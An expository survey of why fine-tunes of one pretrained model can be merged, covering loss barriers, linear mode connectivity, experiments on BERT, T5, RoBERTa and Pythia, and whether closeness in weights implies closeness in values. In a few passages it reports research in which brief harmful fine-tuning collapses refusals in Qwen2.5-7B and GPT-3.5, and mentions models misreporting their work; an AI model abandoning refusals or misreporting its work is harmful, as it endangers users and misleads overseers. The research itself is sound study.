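# Fine-tunes of one pretrained model: why their weights can be merged, and whether closeness in weights means closeness in values

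## Weights, loss barriers and the two questions

Developers of AI systems usually train one neural network at great expense on a broad body of data, and then they or other people adapt copies of it for particular purposes, such as writing code or answering customers. Surprisingly, averaging the corresponding weights (internal numbers) of two networks adapted from the same original usually produces a working network that keeps much of what both could do. Doing this with two networks from separate training runs normally produces a useless one. The operation is called merging, and it is common. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are direct results of merging.

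Models that merge so easily must be alike in some way. Whether they also have similar values and behaviour depends on what it means for two networks to be close.

### Weights and weight space

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a text or an image represented as numbers. Layers of units called neurons multiply these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the products and pass the results on. A large language model has billions of weights.

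Training starts from random weights. After each batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far the outputs were from the right ones, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1.

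Pretraining is the long first training run, on very broad data, that produces the base model. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on narrower data. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the base model's weights and trains a small correction to some of them. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers called a matrix, and LoRA builds the correction to that matrix by multiplying two thin matrices together. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 correction to it is the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. Adding the correction to the frozen weights gives an ordinary network of the original shape.

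Sibling fine-tunes, or siblings, are models fine-tuned separately from the same base model. They may differ in their data, their training method, or only their seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. Siblings are points in the same space as their base model, usually not far from it, and subtracting the base model's coordinates from a sibling's gives that sibling's task vector. Every point on the straight line through two such points is also a complete network that anyone can run and test.

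### The loss barrier

Call the two models θ₁ and θ₂. For any number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂ lies on the line between them, and α = ½ gives the plain average. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as the most by which the loss L of a mixture exceeds the same mixture of the two models' own losses:

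B(θ₁, θ₂) = maximum over α in [0, 1] of L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)]

When B is about zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, a term introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose that θ₁ has a loss of 0.30 and θ₂ a loss of 0.50, and that someone tests five points on the line. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes to illustrate the calculation.

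| α | Weighted average of the two losses | Loss, case A | Excess, case A | Loss, case B | Excess, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (θ₁) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| 0 (θ₂) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In case A the barrier is 1.20, and the average of the two models is far worse than either. In case B no mixture has a higher loss than the weighted average of the two models' losses, so the barrier is zero. The plain average of the two models has a loss of 0.38 and is a good model.

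Not all published barriers use this baseline. Frankle and colleagues subtract the simple mean of the two endpoints, which is 0.40 here, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, still do the same. This changes nothing for case A, but for case B it gives a "barrier" of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 only because θ₂ was the worse model to begin with. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns that a comparison with the mean can mislead when the endpoints perform very differently. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the loss of the worse endpoint, which can understate the barrier. A mixture at α = 0.75 with a loss of 0.48 would count as having no barrier, although its loss is 0.13 above the weighted average. The three versions agree when the endpoints have equal losses, as seeds of one training recipe nearly do, but they can differ for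 models with different skills.

"About zero" also needs a threshold. Frankle and colleagues, who measure error rate instead of loss, test 30 evenly spaced points and count a rise of under 2% as zero. Entezari and colleagues found that testing only the midpoint was enough for their networks, because the excess there differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001.

### Why the average of two unrelated networks fails

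The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically and still have an average that behaves differently. For example, a small network might have one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which multiplies x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two. With weights 1 and −1, the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the network computes the absolute value of x. With weights −1 and 1, the neurons are swapped and the network computes the same function. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes both hidden weights zero, so the output is zero for every input.

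The same holds in a network of any size. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged if the weights into and out of the layer are reordered to match. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and the total for the network is the product of these numbers across its layers. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^55109 equivalent arrangements. Training runs that start from different random weights will almost never reach the same one. The weight at a given position may then help to detect an edge in one network and a colour in the other, and averaging the two gives a weight that does neither.

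Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training would have no barriers between them once their neurons were put in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with algorithms for finding such an order, one of which runs both networks on the same data and pairs up neurons that respond alike. The algorithms removed the barrier between separately trained image classifiers, but Kiss and colleagues point out that this worked only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal and with one particular kind of internal normalisation. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, which suggests that the way ordinary training searches is part of the reason its solutions are easy to connect. Reordering neurons is also not the only way to change the weights without changing the function. In a network like the tiny one above,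 doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it has the same effect. Kiss and colleagues credit the first successful alignment of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to work from 2025 that used a wider class of such symmetries.

A shared base model makes most of this unnecessary. Siblings start with the same neurons in the same positions, with the roles they learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to rearrange them. Song and Zheng give this as the reason siblings merge so much better than unrelated networks. Crisostomi more cautiously calls the fixed arrangement only part of the explanation.

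### Straight lines and curves

"Mode connectivity" without the word "linear" is a much weaker property, because it allows the path between two modes to curve. A mode here is a trained network at a low point of the loss. The straight line between two separately trained networks is fixed by its endpoints and usually crosses a high barrier, but researchers can nearly always find a curved path along which the loss stays low. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses a common form of path, a quadratic curve that bends towards a third point in weight space. An optimiser moves that third point until the loss is low along the whole curve.

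According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the straight line between two models' weights also commonly avoids a loss barrier if the models share the early part of their training or have been aligned using their symmetries. Fine-tunes of one pretrained model meet the first condition.

Only the straight line between two models matters for merging, since their average is the midpoint of that line. We also learn less about two models from a low-loss curve between them than from a low-loss straight line. Lubana and colleagues state that if the network is large enough, some low-loss path exists between any two solutions to a task, even if one classifies pictures by the shape of the object and the other by the background.

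### A basin is relative to a loss and a dataset

A loss basin is a region of weight space in which the straight line between any two models meets no barrier. Which regions are basins depends on the choice of L in the formula. L can be any loss on any set of examples, and changing it changes the loss landscape over the same weights.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences built to defeat simple shortcuts. On one type, which asks whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals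 Generalization Strategies*, later measured the loss along straight lines between the weights of some of these models. Between two models that relied on shared words, there was little or no barrier in the loss on ordinary sentences. Along the same lines, the loss on the shortcut-defeating sentences was high at both ends and fell markedly towards the middle. Juneja and colleagues also caution that, when merging more than two models, the absence of barriers between each pair does not guarantee a low loss in the region between three.

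The shape of the landscape depends on the measure as much as on the examples. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of language models in random directions. They found a basin, with a flat floor and steep sides, when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they used scores based on the probabilities of answers. They also moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, in the direction that ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples had taken them. The model's refusals of harmful requests collapsed quickly, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) also reports very different shapes for safety and capability, but it finds a basin only for safety, whereas Chen and colleagues find one for capabilities too.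 Most of these plots cover the weights around a single model, so they bear on siblings only indirectly.

### Expressed values and behavioural dispositions

"Values" can mean two things, which are tested differently. A model's expressed values are the preferences and judgements it shows in its answers and choices when tested. Researchers measure them by giving the model survey questions, moral dilemmas or choices between pairs of outcomes, then rewording the questions to see whether the answers stay the same. A behavioural disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Researchers measure it by setting up many situations and counting how often the model refuses harmful requests, agrees with a user's false claim, or cheats on a programming task when cheating is easy. The refusal scores of Chen and colleagues measure a disposition. Expressed values and dispositions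 can differ, since a model may answer every question about honesty correctly and still misreport its own work. Neither measure settles whether a model holds values in the way a person does.

L can measure either kind of result. Suppose L is the share of harmful requests a model complies with, and one sibling complies with 5% and another with 95%. If averaging their weights gives a model that complies with 50%, and the other mixtures also fall proportionally between the two, the barrier is zero. The two models are then linearly connected on this measure even though they behave in opposite ways. A zero barrier means only that no mixture has a worse L than the weighted average of the endpoints' values, which can be far apart.

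### The two questions

A shared order of neurons cannot fully explain why fine-tunes of one pretrained model connect without a loss barrier. Networks that start from the same random weights share that order too, yet Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work that found barriers between such networks. Something about starting from a trained network must also matter.

The second question is whether we can infer anything about models' values from the closeness of their weights. This matters in practice because, if two models that differ only slightly from the same base model share its values, an evaluator who has tested one knows roughly what to expect of the other. There is evidence on both sides. Lubana and colleagues found that image classifiers that had learned to rely on a telltale mark often still did so after fine-tuning on images without it, so inherited behavior can survive fine-tuning.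 However, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Lubana and colleagues argue that if no low-loss straight line connects two models, the models use different internal mechanisms. Song and Zheng cite them for a different claim, that such a line implies similar mechanisms. But Lubana and colleagues write that their claims do not rule out a straight line between models that work differently. Their example is a system of linear equations with many solutions, where any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, however differently the two use the inputs.

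## Experiments on the straight line between two models

Starting from the same random weights is not enough to prevent a barrier between two networks. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know how much training the networks must share before the barrier disappears. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies of it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the error rate along the straight line between the two finished copies. They repeated the experiment for many values of k, including k = 0, where the copies share only their random starting weights.

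### Copies of a partly trained network

At k = 0, nearly every network failed the test, with error in the middle of the line rising to the level of random guessing. The exception was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than one percentage point. The larger networks began to connect at the points in training listed below, where an epoch is one pass through all the training images.

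| Network | Training images | Copies connect if they split after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are based on error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 reached this state later, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried.

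The barrier vanishes for copies that split late because of the state of the network at the split, not because they have less training left in which to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run after the split, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) set back to its starting schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

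They also removed most of the weights from these networks and trained the rest. The thinned networks matched the accuracy of the full ones only when there was no barrier between two copies. So a barrier can accompany worse training, at least in networks of this kind.

Sibling fine-tunes resemble copies that split very late, after all of pretraining. But Frankle's copies continued training on the same task after the split, while siblings train on new data, often with a new output layer, and may have different tasks from each other. A separate experiment was therefore needed to test whether siblings also connect.

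### Fine-tunes of one image model

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet separately on four kinds of images: chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and photographs, clip art and quick sketches from the DomainNet dataset. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from random weights on the same images.

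Pairs of fine-tunes generally had no barrier between them on the photographs, the sketches or the X-rays, and some mixtures did slightly better than either endpoint. Pairs of networks trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights. On the X-rays, even the best and final states of a single run from scratch had a small barrier between them, while those of the fine-tuning runs had none.

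Neyshabur and colleagues extended the line past the two fine-tunes until the error rose, to find how far the low-error region reached. For photographs, the average test error within the region was 21.1%, and the error at a typical point was within about 0.4 percentage points of that average. The average was 21.5% for clip art and 32.9% for sketches, with deviations about as small. They found no such region for any pair of networks trained from scratch.

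Fine-tunes also have weights closer together than those of networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the weights. On photographs, two fine-tunes were 193 units apart and two networks trained from scratch were 815 apart. But closeness probably doesn't fully explain why fine-tunes have no barrier between them. On the X-rays, the fine-tunes were 200 units apart and the networks trained from scratch were only 255 apart, yet there was still a barrier between the networks trained from scratch.

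The same experiment gives some early evidence about behaviour. Two fine-tunes made similar mistakes, with fewer images that one classified correctly and the other got wrong than for a fine-tune and a network trained from scratch. These were mistakes on the task that both models had just learned, so they are weak evidence of how fine-tunes compare on unfamiliar inputs. The fine-tunes' internal processing was also alike, more so in the early layers, which detect general visual features, than in the late layers, which turn those features into a decision. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two ResNet-50s fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82 in the first block of layers, 0.41 in the third and 0.16 in the last. Two networks trained from scratch scored 0.04 in the last block and below 0.01 in all the others.

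### Fine-tunes of one language model

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in language models in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5-base, a language model from Google, on MNLI and ReCoRD. MNLI, the task McCoy and colleagues gave to BERT, involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension. For each pair of fine-tunes, they tested 24 evenly spaced mixtures.

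Fine-tunes that differed only in the order of their examples connected well. So did fine-tunes that started from slightly different points, which Qin and colleagues created by adding different random noise to the pretrained weights. They also split the MNLI training data in half and fine-tuned one model on each half. These models also connected, although they had no training examples in common, so memory of the same examples cannot be the reason.

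The results were different for adapters, which are small modules that developers insert into a frozen base model and train on their own. Here the adapters had about 2.4% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Two sets of adapters with the same random starting weights connected almost as well as full fine-tunes. With different random starting weights, performance fell significantly between them, and in some cases longer training made this worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that having more trainable weights may make models easier to connect. Another possible explanation is the order of neurons. An adapter's neurons have no roles left over from pretraining, so two adapters with different random starts can learn roles in different orders, as two unrelated networks can. If that is right, a shared base model helps to connect only the weights that come from it.

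Qin and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from scratch and saved it at various stages. From each stage, they fine-tuned two copies on MNLI and tested models along the straight line between them. The drop in performance along the line had disappeared by about 6,250 pretraining steps, which took roughly 5% of the computation used for the original BERT. Frankle's image classifiers also needed only a fairly short period of shared training.

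Other experiments used pairs of models fine-tuned on different datasets. In one pair, the first model was fine-tuned on MNLI and the second on ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task. Along the line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily and accuracy on ANLI rose almost steadily. Neither accuracy dropped far below the lower of its two endpoint values. Two models trained to recognise positive and negative reviews, one on film reviews and one on Yelp reviews, gave similar results.

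When two models were fine-tuned on different tasks, each performed close to random guessing on the other's task. Qin and colleagues call such models disconnected, although the loss barrier does not measure this, because it compares each mixture with both endpoints on a single dataset. Pretraining the base model for longer widened the stretch of the line where mixtures could do both tasks. By 60,000 pretraining steps, no stretch remained where mixtures were poor at both.

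Qin and colleagues set no numerical threshold for a good connection. They averaged only three runs for each setting, so they could easily have missed an uncommon exception.

### BERT fine-tunes in separate basins

Juneja and colleagues found such exceptions in the same year by comparing many more models. They used the 100 BERT fine-tunes on MNLI that McCoy and colleagues had made, and made 100 of their own on QQP, the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Within each of these sets, the models differed only in the seed, which fixed the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the new output layer. A third set of 48 models were fine-tuned on CoLA, the task of telling acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, and differed only in the order of the examples.

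For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues picked the five models that did best and the five that did worst on HANS, a test made of shortcut-defeating sentences. Two models from the same group connected well on ordinary MNLI sentences, but a model from the best group and one from the worst typically had a barrier between them. All ten models shared a base model, dataset and training recipe.

#### The convexity gap

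To sort all the models in this way, Juneja and colleagues needed a single number for each pair. The ordinary loss barrier was not ideal because it can miss a hump when mixtures of siblings have lower loss than the siblings themselves, as they often do. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.50. No point is above 0.50, so the barrier between the endpoints is zero, but a model moving from the second point to the fourth would have to cross the hump in the middle.

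The convexity gap counts such humps. It is the highest barrier on any part of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = maximum over γ and β in [0, 1] of B(γθ₁ + (1−γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1−β)θ₂)

B is the loss barrier as Entezari and colleagues define it, and γ and β are the two ends of the part of the line being examined. In the example, the part from the second point to the fourth has a barrier of 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, so the convexity gap is 0.12. Juneja and colleagues divided each line into ten equal steps and measured the loss on 512 random examples.

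They then ran a standard clustering method on the table of gaps, which divided the models into groups with small gaps within each group and large gaps between groups. The method used only the loss on ordinary examples of the task, not results from HANS or any other diagnostic test, so any link between the groups and those results would be a real finding.

#### Two ways of reading a sentence

The method found a larger and a smaller cluster for every task.

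| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation with correct labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clearest result is on MNLI, where 12 of the 100 models fell into the smaller cluster. The diagnostic figures in that row come from the part of HANS with the doctor and lawyer example, where models that rely on shared words score poorly. Models in the smaller cluster almost always relied on that shortcut, treating a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words.

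Another part of HANS tests a shortcut that depends on grammar. "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains the complete clause "the dog barked", and a model that treats any such clause as true will wrongly classify it as implied by the sentence. The models that avoided this mistake tended to be in the smaller cluster, so neither cluster was better in every respect. They seem to have avoided it because they did not use syntax and so did not pick out clauses. The larger cluster had learned something about sentence structure, and with it a shortcut based on structure.

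For QQP, the diagnostic test was PAWS, which has pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, such as "Is Java harder than Python?" and "Is Python harder than Java?" The clusters differed by only 0.012 on PAWS. Relative to the spread within the larger cluster, they differed more on the ordinary test than on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to word order may not be what separates the QQP models.

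The CoLA result is weaker still because it rests on one model out of 48, which accounted for all the large gaps and formed the smaller "cluster" by itself. That model did better than the rest on sentences from linguistics papers that had supplied no training data.

In the MNLI experiment, cluster membership explains only part of the variation that McCoy and colleagues had found, mainly the low scores. The larger cluster averaged 30.1%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so most of its members were also relying on shared words much of the time. Their scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

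#### Other explanations

Juneja and colleagues tested several other explanations for the barriers. One was that fine-tuning had swapped neurons around, in which case the models could be alike except for the order of their neurons, as two unrelated networks can be. They ran the alignment method of Ainsworth and colleagues, and it found nothing to reorder. They also tested whether the models that ignore syntax sit in narrower valleys, where any change to the weights raises the loss. The sharpness of the loss around a model predicted its HANS score poorly, while the model's cluster predicted it much better.

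Too little training does not fully explain the smaller cluster. On QQP, its models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one as training continued, but those deep inside moved further in.

Most of the gaps on MNLI did shrink, and the strong clusters disappeared, when Juneja and colleagues first trained the new output layer with the rest of BERT frozen and then fine-tuned the whole network. A random output layer sends large and fairly arbitrary corrections back into the network at the start of fine-tuning, which may be enough to push some runs into another basin. This cannot be the only cause, because the CoLA runs all started with the same output layer and one still ended up separate from the others.

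#### RoBERTa, which did not split

In an appendix to the same paper, Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tunes did much better on the shared-words part of HANS and formed no clear clusters, which limits the main result. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT could still have benefited from more pretraining. Fine-tunes of a base model with more pretraining might learn fewer distinct strategies.

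That explanation is plausible, but comparing two base models cannot confirm it, since the objective and the training settings changed too. It also does not account for the barriers between the RoBERTa models, which were about as large as those between the BERT models but did not sort the models into groups. Longer pretraining may therefore have removed the link between barriers and this shortcut without removing the barriers.

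This result may be compatible with the smooth lines that Qin and colleagues found between fine-tunes of T5 and RoBERTa. They mostly report accuracy, which can hold steady while the loss rises, and they looked for a drop below the endpoints, so a hump of the kind in the example would not have counted. Chance may also have played a part. With 12 models in one cluster and 88 in the other, only 21% of possible pairs contain one of each. If T5 had a minority cluster of that size, three random pairs would include no such mixed pair nearly half the time.

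The image results are harder to compare. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that there are more sharply different ways to get a text task right, because grammar organises a whole sentence at once, while an image classifier can do well by combining local textures. They also think image models might turn out to have several basins if researchers sorted the models by the misleading cues they rely on.

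### Models that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues deliberately built such a difference into image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to photographs from CIFAR-10, in a position that depended on the object in the picture. The box is much easier to learn than the object, so networks trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the box's position. Other networks trained on the same photographs without boxes and had to learn about the objects.

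After training, Lubana and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the test images. They removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and swapped the picture behind it. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes leave both unaffected. This definition is precise but depends on which changes are tested, so two models that are similar with respect to the box may still differ in a way nobody tested.

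There was always a loss barrier on the straight line between a network that relied on boxes and one that recognised objects, and reordering their neurons to match did not remove it. A quadratic curve joined the two networks with low loss. But no curve also kept the loss low on all the altered test sets, since the reliance on the box has to change somewhere along the curve.

In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and still relied on boxes when they were present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer responded to the box. A barrier also appeared at small learning rates if the box had predicted the object perfectly during the first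 training run, because the network had learned nothing reusable about objects and had to learn a new mechanism during fine-tuning.

If barriers go with changed mechanisms, forcing a barrier might help change a mechanism. Lubana and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that forces one. One term in its training loss raises the loss, up to a limit, on the straight line between the fine-tuned and original weights. Another makes the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes more similar. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that had boxes in 60% of its original training images. Random guessing would score 10%.

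| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a forced barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, wrong picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a network that looked successful on clean photographs but still followed the box whenever there was one, while the new method produced a network that ignored the box. Lubana and colleagues found that the method needed both the barrier and the other term, which determines which cue the network gives up. The method worked less well on a harder set of images with 100 classes. When 90% of the original training images in that set had contained boxes, the resulting network still followed the box 46% of the time when the picture in front of it was swapped.

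### Unrelated transformers

All the siblings above could be averaged without alignment. Unrelated networks must be aligned first, which was long difficult for transformers. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) report aligning separately pretrained language models with up to about 7 billion weights.

Reordering neurons is one of a transformer's many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output exactly the same. Its attention heads, which process text in parallel, can also be reordered. Inside a head, one matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if a partner matrix is multiplied by the inverse. Each layer also reads from and adds to a running list of numbers for every word, and this list can be rotated if every layer compensates.

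Li and Shen began by choosing the changes that made two models' weights as similar as possible. This lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04 between two models with 160 million weights from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. At 410 million weights, it raised the barrier. A method that Theus and colleagues published in 2025 works better because it uses training to adjust the changes so that the mixtures themselves have lower loss. In Li and Shen's tests, it reduced the barrier for the smaller pair to 0.39. Their own version, which adjusts both models instead of only one, reduced it to 0.18. They prove that adjusting both adds no new possibilities, but it seems to make good solutions easier to find.

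| Pair of separately trained models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different web text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The barriers are measured in the usual language-model loss. A barrier of 3.74 means the typical probability of the correct next word is about 42 times lower for the worst mixture than for the original models, while a barrier of 0.18 means it is about 1.2 times lower.

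These figures make the connection look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text and measured the barrier on the same kind of text. Second, the barrier compares the loss in the middle only with the loss of the original models. In the largest Pythia pair, mixtures close to either end had lower loss on this text than the original models, and the loss then rose again towards the middle. The convexity gap would include the whole rise, and on the published figures it is at least 0.48.

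Averaging the aligned models also reduced their abilities. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the single score given for the two original Pythia models with 1 billion weights was 83.9%, and their average after alignment scored 64.4%. On the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%. So a low barrier on one kind of text did not preserve the models' abilities on other tasks. Li and Shen describe this check as preliminary and think that training the alignment further might help.

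Barriers between unrelated models are hard to interpret. The barrier of 1.53 between the OLMo pair could mean that the two models compute their answers in different ways, or that the method failed to find the best alignment. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all have some influence. A barrier between siblings is easier to interpret because there is usually nothing to align.

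### Inferring behaviour from a barrier

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models use different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them that no symmetry removes. They show that this holds for a very simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones. Even if the conjecture is true, the absence of a barrier does not imply that two models share their mechanisms.

The experiments contain counterexamples to that inference. Fine-tunes on MNLI and ANLI had no valley between them, though each beat the other on its own dataset. The gaps within the larger cluster of BERT models were small, but scores on the shared-words test varied widely. Lubana and colleagues themselves expect that a straight line can join two different mechanisms if both are about equally simple to learn. A search for barriers could then fail to distinguish two models with different bad habits of similar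 simplicity.

A barrier between siblings is more informative, but it does not show what the difference is. For BERT on MNLI, researchers could trace the difference to syntax because HANS already existed. For QQP, they had a diagnostic test, but it fitted poorly. For RoBERTa, they found barriers of similar size but could not explain what they meant.

Juneja and colleagues also showed directly that behaviour can change while the task loss barely changes. They connected a BERT model that relied on word overlap to one that relied on it less, using a curve along which the loss on MNLI was nearly constant. The loss on HANS rose to a peak along the same curve.

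The same could happen with a disposition such as flattery or a willingness to help with harmful requests, if the measured loss does not depend on it. In all these experiments, the loss or error scored class labels or the next word of a text. The models were mostly small classifiers from 2020 to 2022, whose tasks did not involve refusing requests or expressing preferences. To find out whether siblings are connected in their values, researchers would have to test the mixtures along the line with questions about values, and report both how far apart the two endpoints are and whether there is a barrier between them.

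## Theory: why siblings connect, and what that says about behaviour

A loss barrier can exist between two models only if the loss bends downwards somewhere on the straight line between their weights, as it does at the top of a hill. How high the barrier can be depends on how sharply the loss bends and how long the line is. A short calculation makes this exact and gives the simplest explanation of why siblings connect.

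### The curvature bound

Let d = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ be the distance between two models, and let h(α) be the loss of the mixture αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂. The curvature of the loss along the line between the models is its second derivative with respect to distance, which is positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Suppose the curvature is at least −μ everywhere on the line, for some μ ≥ 0. Moving α from 0 to 1 covers the distance d, so h″(α) is d² times the curvature, and is therefore at least −μd².

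Now take the excess of the loss over the weighted average of the two endpoints, and subtract an arch that is zero at both ends:

g(α) = h(α) − [αh(1) + (1−α)h(0)] − ½μd²α(1−α)

The part in square brackets is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero. Subtracting the arch adds μd² to the second derivative. The second derivative of g is therefore never negative, which means that g never bends downwards. A function that is zero at both ends and never bends downwards cannot be above zero in between. The excess is therefore at most ½μd²α(1−α), which is largest at α = ½:

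B(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² / 8

For example, if μ is 0.4 and the models are 1 unit apart, the barrier is at most 0.4 × 1 / 8 = 0.05. At 5 units apart, the limit is 0.4 × 25 / 8 = 1.25. In the usual language-model loss, a barrier of 0.05 lowers the typical probability of the correct next word by about 5%, while one of 1.25 divides it by about 3.5. The second pair may still have no barrier, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

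Song and Zheng give the same limit for the midpoint, but they assume that both upward and downward curvature are limited in every direction and that the loss is nearly level at both models. The calculation above needs only the limit on downward curvature along the line, because upward curvature, as in steep valley walls, cannot create a barrier.

### Why siblings stay close

Short fine-tuning keeps the distance small. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, give a limit on how far a model can move from its base model in training time t:

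‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖ · t

Lip(f) is the most the outputs can change per unit of movement in weight space. The next factor is the base model's total error on the fine-tuning examples X, whose correct answers are Y. The limit assumes a squared-error loss, for which training speed depends on the current error and on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The error does not grow during training, so the speed stays below its initial limit.

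A pretrained model often already has features that suit the new task, in which case it needs only a short training run. If every sibling stays within a distance R of the base model, any two are at most 2R apart, and the barrier between them is at most μR²/2. Doubling the training time t doubles the limit on R and quadruples the limit on the barrier. Developers can also add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the base model. This replaces the factor t in the limit on R with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ however long training lasts.

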